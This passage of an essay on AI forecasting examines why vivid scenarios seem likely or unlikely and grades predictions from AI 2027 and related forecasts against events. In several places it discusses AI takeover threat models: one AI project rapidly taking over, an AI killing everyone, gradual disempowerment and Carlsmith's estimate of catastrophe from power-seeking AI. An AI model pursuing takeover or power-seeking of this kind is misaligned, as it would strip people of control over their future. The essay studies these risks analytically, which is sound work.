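It is less clear whether the exercises made predictions worse, and two exercises about two countries are too few to settle the question. Econlib reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence for a loss of accuracy as limited.

Someone who reads the Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios, each with two endings, could also easily give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. If each of the ten endings seems to have a 20 percent chance, the total is 200 percent, which leaves no room for futures the writers didn't think of. Dividing each estimate by the total makes the estimates add up to 100 percent. For example, an expert whose estimates add up to 158 percent would lower a 30 percent estimate to 19 percent. But this method assumes that all the estimates are equally inflated. Tetlock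 found more inflation in estimates for stories about change, so those estimates would probably still be too high.

### A long story can be unlikely and its ending likely

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step convincing may be surprised that all ten together are so unlikely.

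| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

*Chance that every step happens.*

The outcome of a story can be much more likely than the story itself. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely, and ends with one company dominating AI. Only three of the steps are necessary for that outcome. The other seven add details, such as which company it is, who steals what and in which month. The outcome is then at least 51 percent likely, because the three steps can happen without the other seven. If another route to the same outcome opens up half the time when a necessary step fails, the chance of getting past each necessary step rises to 90 percent, and the outcome becomes about 73 percent likely.

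Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios will underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. For example, a careful plan that needs ten independent parts to work, each with a 95 percent chance, fails about 40 percent of the time. People can easily imagine the plan working, but no single story of how it fails is convincing.

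This applies to both dramatic and deliberative scenarios. *AI 2027* has so many details that even Kokotajlo doesn't expect an exact match. *AI 2040* also depends on a long series of events, since two rival governments would have to keep a deal for more than ten years. "AI will spread gradually through many hands" sounds like a safer prediction than either, partly because it is so vague. The fair comparison is with an equally vague statement, such as "AI will improve itself faster than people can respond."

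### Why dramatic scenarios might seem too likely

Bostrom introduced the term "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on human extinction. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* (2010) defines it as predicting events that make good stories, although real events don't have to. Bostrom's example was that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a fight, because that would be dull. Audiences may find sudden extinction less realistic than a film in which heroes defeat an army of robots, even if sudden extinction is much more probable.

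Good-story bias favors scenarios with opponents, a struggle and a last-minute decision, such as the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*. It doesn't favor every dramatic scenario. An AI that killed everyone in an afternoon would settle history very quickly, but it would give a novelist little to write about. Gradual disempowerment would also make a poor film, so people may underestimate how likely it is for the same reason. This is a reasonable conjecture, but Bostrom did not measure how much films change anyone's estimates.

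Vinding's *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios* offers two further conjectures about the idea that one AI system or project could rapidly take over. The first draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that people evolved in egalitarian bands that joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. If so, people may be especially alert to upstarts and see them where none exist. The second draws on Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture shapes thinking and argues that Westerners in particular explain events by the qualities of individuals, which attracts them to the heroic theory of invention.

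Vinding presents these arguments as reasons for somewhat more skepticism and says they don't refute a sudden takeover. Boehm's bands presumably watched for upstarts because upstarts were a real danger, and a tendency to notice a danger is not evidence that it is imaginary. Henrich's argument has better support from the history of invention, although that history also includes cases where one person or project changed the timing by years. Neither argument bears much on an intelligence explosion in which all the leading labs speed up together, since that story has no hero or upstart.

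Fiction may also influence predictions directly. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the COVID-19 pandemic. The film's virus kills 25 to 30 percent of the people it infects, some within 48 hours. COVID-19 killed at most about 1 percent of infected people under 70, usually after two weeks or more. The post suggests being more skeptical of a prediction if it would make a successful film, would mean that we live in "interesting" times, and is supposed to come true within three or four decades.

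*AI 2027* fits all three descriptions. But one film and one pandemic are anecdotal evidence, and the author chose them to make the point. The post's better argument is about who makes predictions. The author guesses that far fewer people would work on AI safety if they knew that human-level AI would not arrive before 2150. The people who write about an imminent burst are therefore mostly people who already expect one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

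The effect of fear on our sense of what is likely is better documented. Montgomery and Nelson describe research on "probability neglect", in which frightened people treat a possible event as a probable one. They also cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who noted that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it favored weapons that could launch at a moment's notice, and those weapons made an accidental war more likely.

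In *The end of the world isn't as likely as humans fighting back*, the futurist Jamais Cascio argues that apocalyptic scenarios are lazy because their writers don't have to work out how different communities would resist, adapt or recover. This is a fair criticism of many disaster stories. But Cascio makes an exception for an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, and people who fear superintelligence think it would be more like the asteroid than an ordinary crisis. Whether they are right depends on how powerful the AI would be, and we can't learn that from a rule about good storytelling.

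### Why dramatic scenarios might seem too unlikely

People can also dismiss a prediction because it sounds like fiction. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914, and Leo Szilard, who later patented the idea of a chain reaction, read it in 1932. In 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb exploded, a warning about such bombs would have failed all three of the science fiction tests, because the bombs had already been the plot of a book, they promised very interesting times, and Szilard expected the danger soon.

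Small probabilities are easy to round down to zero. Montgomery and Nelson report that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. People also find an event easier to imagine if something similar has happened before, so armies prepare for wars like the last one. Montgomery and Nelson think this leads people planning for AI to concentrate on existing systems and neglect new and more disruptive ones.

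Their own advice has some of the same bias. They recommend that scenario writers change as little as possible about the world and avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology, such as an approaching singularity. This rule excludes many far-fetched scenarios, but a writer who followed it in early 1938 would have left out the atomic bomb, because nobody had yet discovered fission.

Beliefs about the past can make sudden change seem unlikely too. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently if they were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations. Someone who believes that large forces determine history will probably be unimpressed by the story of Petrov's false alarm, and will find it hard to believe that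 a few people in a laboratory could decide how AI turns out.

#### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is a misuse of the arithmetic in the table above. Someone who wants an outcome to look improbable can split it into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who estimated in August 2015 that Donald Trump, the eventual Republican nominee, had about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination. Silver reached this figure by giving Trump at best a 50 percent chance of getting through each of six stages.

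One surprise doesn't prove that a 2 percent estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky identifies real mistakes in how people reach such numbers. People forget that the probability for each stage should assume that the earlier stages went well. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start. If the six chances had been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, the combined chance would have been 14 percent rather than 2 percent. People also hesitate to use figures close to 100 percent, and they leave out other routes to the same result.

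Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI uses this method with more care. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, ranging from 40 to 95 percent, and got about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would give 12 percent, so small changes that no one could easily defend or rule out are enough to double the answer. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

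Splitting an outcome into stages can be useful because it shows which step people disagree about, and some outcomes do need every step to go right. A good check is to split the opposite outcome too. For example, "no sudden AI breakthrough for 20 years" has 20 stages, one for each year, and at 95 percent a year it has only a 36 percent chance. If an outcome and its opposite both look improbable when split, at least one of the calculations is wrong.

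### How much to correct

The experiments justify estimating how likely an outcome is before reading a story about it, then asking whether the story gave a reason to change the estimate or only made the outcome easier to picture. They also justify including "something else" among the possibilities and checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Counting cases also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made that mistake. For AI, a reader could imagine 100 futures, count those in which AI takes over AI research by 2030, and then count how many of those also have one company far ahead. The second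 number can't be higher than the first.

Training of this kind helps modestly. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave forecasters less than an hour of training during a four-year series of tournaments on world events, and their accuracy was 6 to 11 percent better than that of untrained forecasters. The training has to guard against opposite mistakes. In a 2015 seminar published by Edge, Tetlock said that people can predict too much change or too little, and can see a situation as more or less unusual than it is. He also recommended scenarios for thinking about the past, because imagining how events could have gone differently reminds people how uncertain they once were.

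These biases may explain why people believe a scenario, but they don't show that it is false. Regardless of good-story bias, whether AI research would accelerate depends on how much progress research effort produces, and whether a treaty would hold depends on what inspectors could detect.

Correcting for a bias can justify lowering or raising an estimate, but seldom to near zero. Suppose a reader thinks a dramatic takeoff is 30 percent likely, then concludes that vivid stories have tripled the odds they assign to it. Dividing their odds of 3 to 7 by three gives 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5 percent. That is a large correction, but few governments would ignore a 12.5 percent chance of something that could decide their country's future.

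## How have scenarios and forecasts fared against events?

Readers who distrust their reaction to a vivid scenario can check how earlier ones turned out. Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios are the best place to start because he dates his claims and several people have graded them. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *AI 2027* followed in April 2025.

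### Turning a story into claims

To score a story, a grader breaks it into claims, gives each one a date and a threshold, and compares it with what happened. Vague sentences are hard to score this way. For example, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader named Jonny, turns a remark about growing hype into the claim that hype was growing in 2022. That claim has a date but no threshold, so its grade depends on the grader's judgment.

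Jonny found 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024 and scored each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Multiplying the two scores gives 2 points for a correct prediction of something everybody knew and 10 for a correct prediction with no trend behind it. Nineteen claims were fully right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims fully right for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024.

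These grades are rough. Jonny spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The choice of evidence also matters. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10^25 operations. Jonny graded this as right but cited a model that took one-fourteenth as many, until a commenter pointed out one that took 3 × 10^25.

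*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the same essay with Kokotajlo himself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is the main grading of *AI 2027*, by two people who both helped write the scenario.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict and grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 essay: in 2023, the biggest models earn back their training costs within about a year | Training cost over $100 million, and OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion | Right: Jonny, Collier |
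| 2021 essay: in 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse, and nearly all the new factories were late | Wrong: Jonny, Collier |
| 2021 essay: by 2026, American liberals and conservatives use separate online technology | Some partisan sites exist, but many people on the left still use X | Wrong: Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent | Too fast: Lifland and Kokotajlo |
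| *AI 2027*: the leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow: Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: the leading American company is three to nine months ahead in late 2025 | Zero to two months | Lead too long: Lifland and Kokotajlo |

A scenario can predict an outcome correctly but be wrong about its causes. Kokotajlo expected AI agents that could browse the web and work on their own for long periods to appear in 2025, which was close to what happened. But he thought companies would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. The companies actually used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

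Other claims can't be graded because nobody has measured the outcome. Kokotajlo expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has seen. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without the public knowing, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

### How closely have events followed *AI 2027*?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was moving at about 65 percent of the pace in their story. The story has AI going from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

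The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about compute. Averaging by category, to keep compute from dominating, gave 58 to 66 percent. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August. Faster revenue growth accounts for some of the rise, but they also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been conspicuously slow. An assessment by an outside grader using a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

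The most contested grade concerns the progress multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, its pace was 17 percent of what the story predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts considered this the most important part of the forecast, since the whole plot depends on it. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025. He thinks the multiplier started lower than the story assumed but has risen about as fast as expected.

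That is a reasonable defense, but nobody can observe the multiplier directly, and people estimate it poorly. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

The forecasters have also moved their dates later and then earlier. They thought progress in 2025 was slow, and around the end of that year they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Less than a year later, they had shifted their dates earlier, toward 2027.

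### What surveys and tournaments predicted

Survey respondents give numbers from the start, so their forecasts are easier to score than stories. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, which recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

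| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
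| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first two forecasts predicted smaller gains than they appear to, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting scores to 24 and 71.7 percent. Revenue was the biggest surprise, and even enthusiasts underestimated it. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

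Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

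Todd's own forecasts for two AI benchmarks were too low. In August 2025, as part of a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Models scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year early.

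Forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his prediction pure fantasy.

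Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but the forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also misread the early part of the curve. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

These misses all come from the same 18 months, and anyone who didn't expect the faster trend to continue would have been wrong on most of the questions at once, so the misses shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. The errors were also not all in the same direction. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may be too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

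#### Do the tests measure real work?

The energy writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI does well on benchmarks but thinks they are poor evidence about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, AI can handle tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times as long.

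Naam acknowledges that Kokotajlo's team had warned of such a gap, and METR thought it might be as large as tenfold. A hundredfold gap would close after about seven doublings, or four years if task length doubled every seven months. But OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly than that forecast between June and October 2026, so the gap has been widening. Some of the gap may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, but a forecast can still predict a test score correctly and badly misjudge what the score means.

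### Why the record is thin

Sarma and colleagues point out that few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates. Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many settled questions, enough to see whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which can happen only once.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to match a human brain and when developers could afford it, and arrived at a date in the 2050s for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right that growing compute would drive progress but put the date about twenty years too late. The first judgment is based on events, but the second is based on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

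Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning scores get too close to the maximum to show further progress, and test questions leak into companies' training data. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 94 percent in under two years, so it can no longer settle arguments about what comes next.

Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently in a survey can move the forecast dates by 10 to 15 years. Between two surveys about a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Changes this large within a year show that the dates were not precise. The shift toward earlier dates is more informative because it also appears in prediction markets and in models based on compute.

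### What the record can and cannot test

Most graded claims are about how fast AI improves, and on those, people who expected rapid progress have done better. There is less evidence about whether AI would improve itself in a sudden burst. Second Thoughts argued that believers and skeptics make much the same predictions until AI can do nearly everything people can. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, though he worried that people would fail to recognize it. The 2025 survey supports Second Thoughts' view, since forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

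A reader commenting on the newsletter argued that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which they then change enormously. Accurate predictions in the first do not show that the second will happen. The pace estimate has the same limit, because it can be used to date the enormous change only if events keep following the scenario.

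Far fewer claims concern who controls AI, and several of those predicted more concentration than occurred. The leading American lab was less far ahead of its rivals than in *AI 2027*. Unlike in the story, China had not merged its AI projects by August 2026, although Lifland and colleagues found that Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, and the clearest miss is his claim that open-source models would fade. These misses are evidence against an early runaway leader, but weak evidence about a later one, since a lead matters most once AI does the research.

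The record offers little evidence on whether societies can choose a technology's path. The closest evidence concerns public concern about AI, which forecasters overestimated. Lifland and colleagues call this their biggest error, though they suspect they picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than it had been a year earlier.

Their forecasts now also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed it down, the forecasts would no longer apply, but they would not be wrong. To learn how government choices would change events, forecasters would have to predict what would happen under each choice. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists such conditional questions as an unsolved problem. Only one of the possible futures happens,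 so if the United States and China never sign a treaty, nobody can score a forecast of its effects.

### When a scenario changes what it predicts

A scenario about AI can affect the people it describes, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. If officials read in *AI 2027* that secrecy and racing end in disaster and then act to prevent it, the scenario will look wrong because they heeded it. If they notice mainly that China is only months behind, they may race harder and help make the scenario come true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can't control which lesson readers take from the scenario.

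Some of those readers are in government. Antena 3 reports that US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview about an AI arms race with China. On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. Neither event shows that the story changed anyone's decisions. American officials were already worried about Chinese AI before it appeared, and had begun restricting chip exports to China in 2022.

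The 2021 essay may have had a small but more traceable effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that the essay's accuracy caught OpenAI's attention, and the company hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year later.

Clearer evidence of whether *AI 2027* influenced events would have to come from inside governments, such as a memo that cited the scenario and changed a plan, or officials' written estimates from before and after they read it. Without such evidence, a grader who finds that events departed from the scenario can't tell whether the forecast was mistaken or the scenario itself changed what happened.
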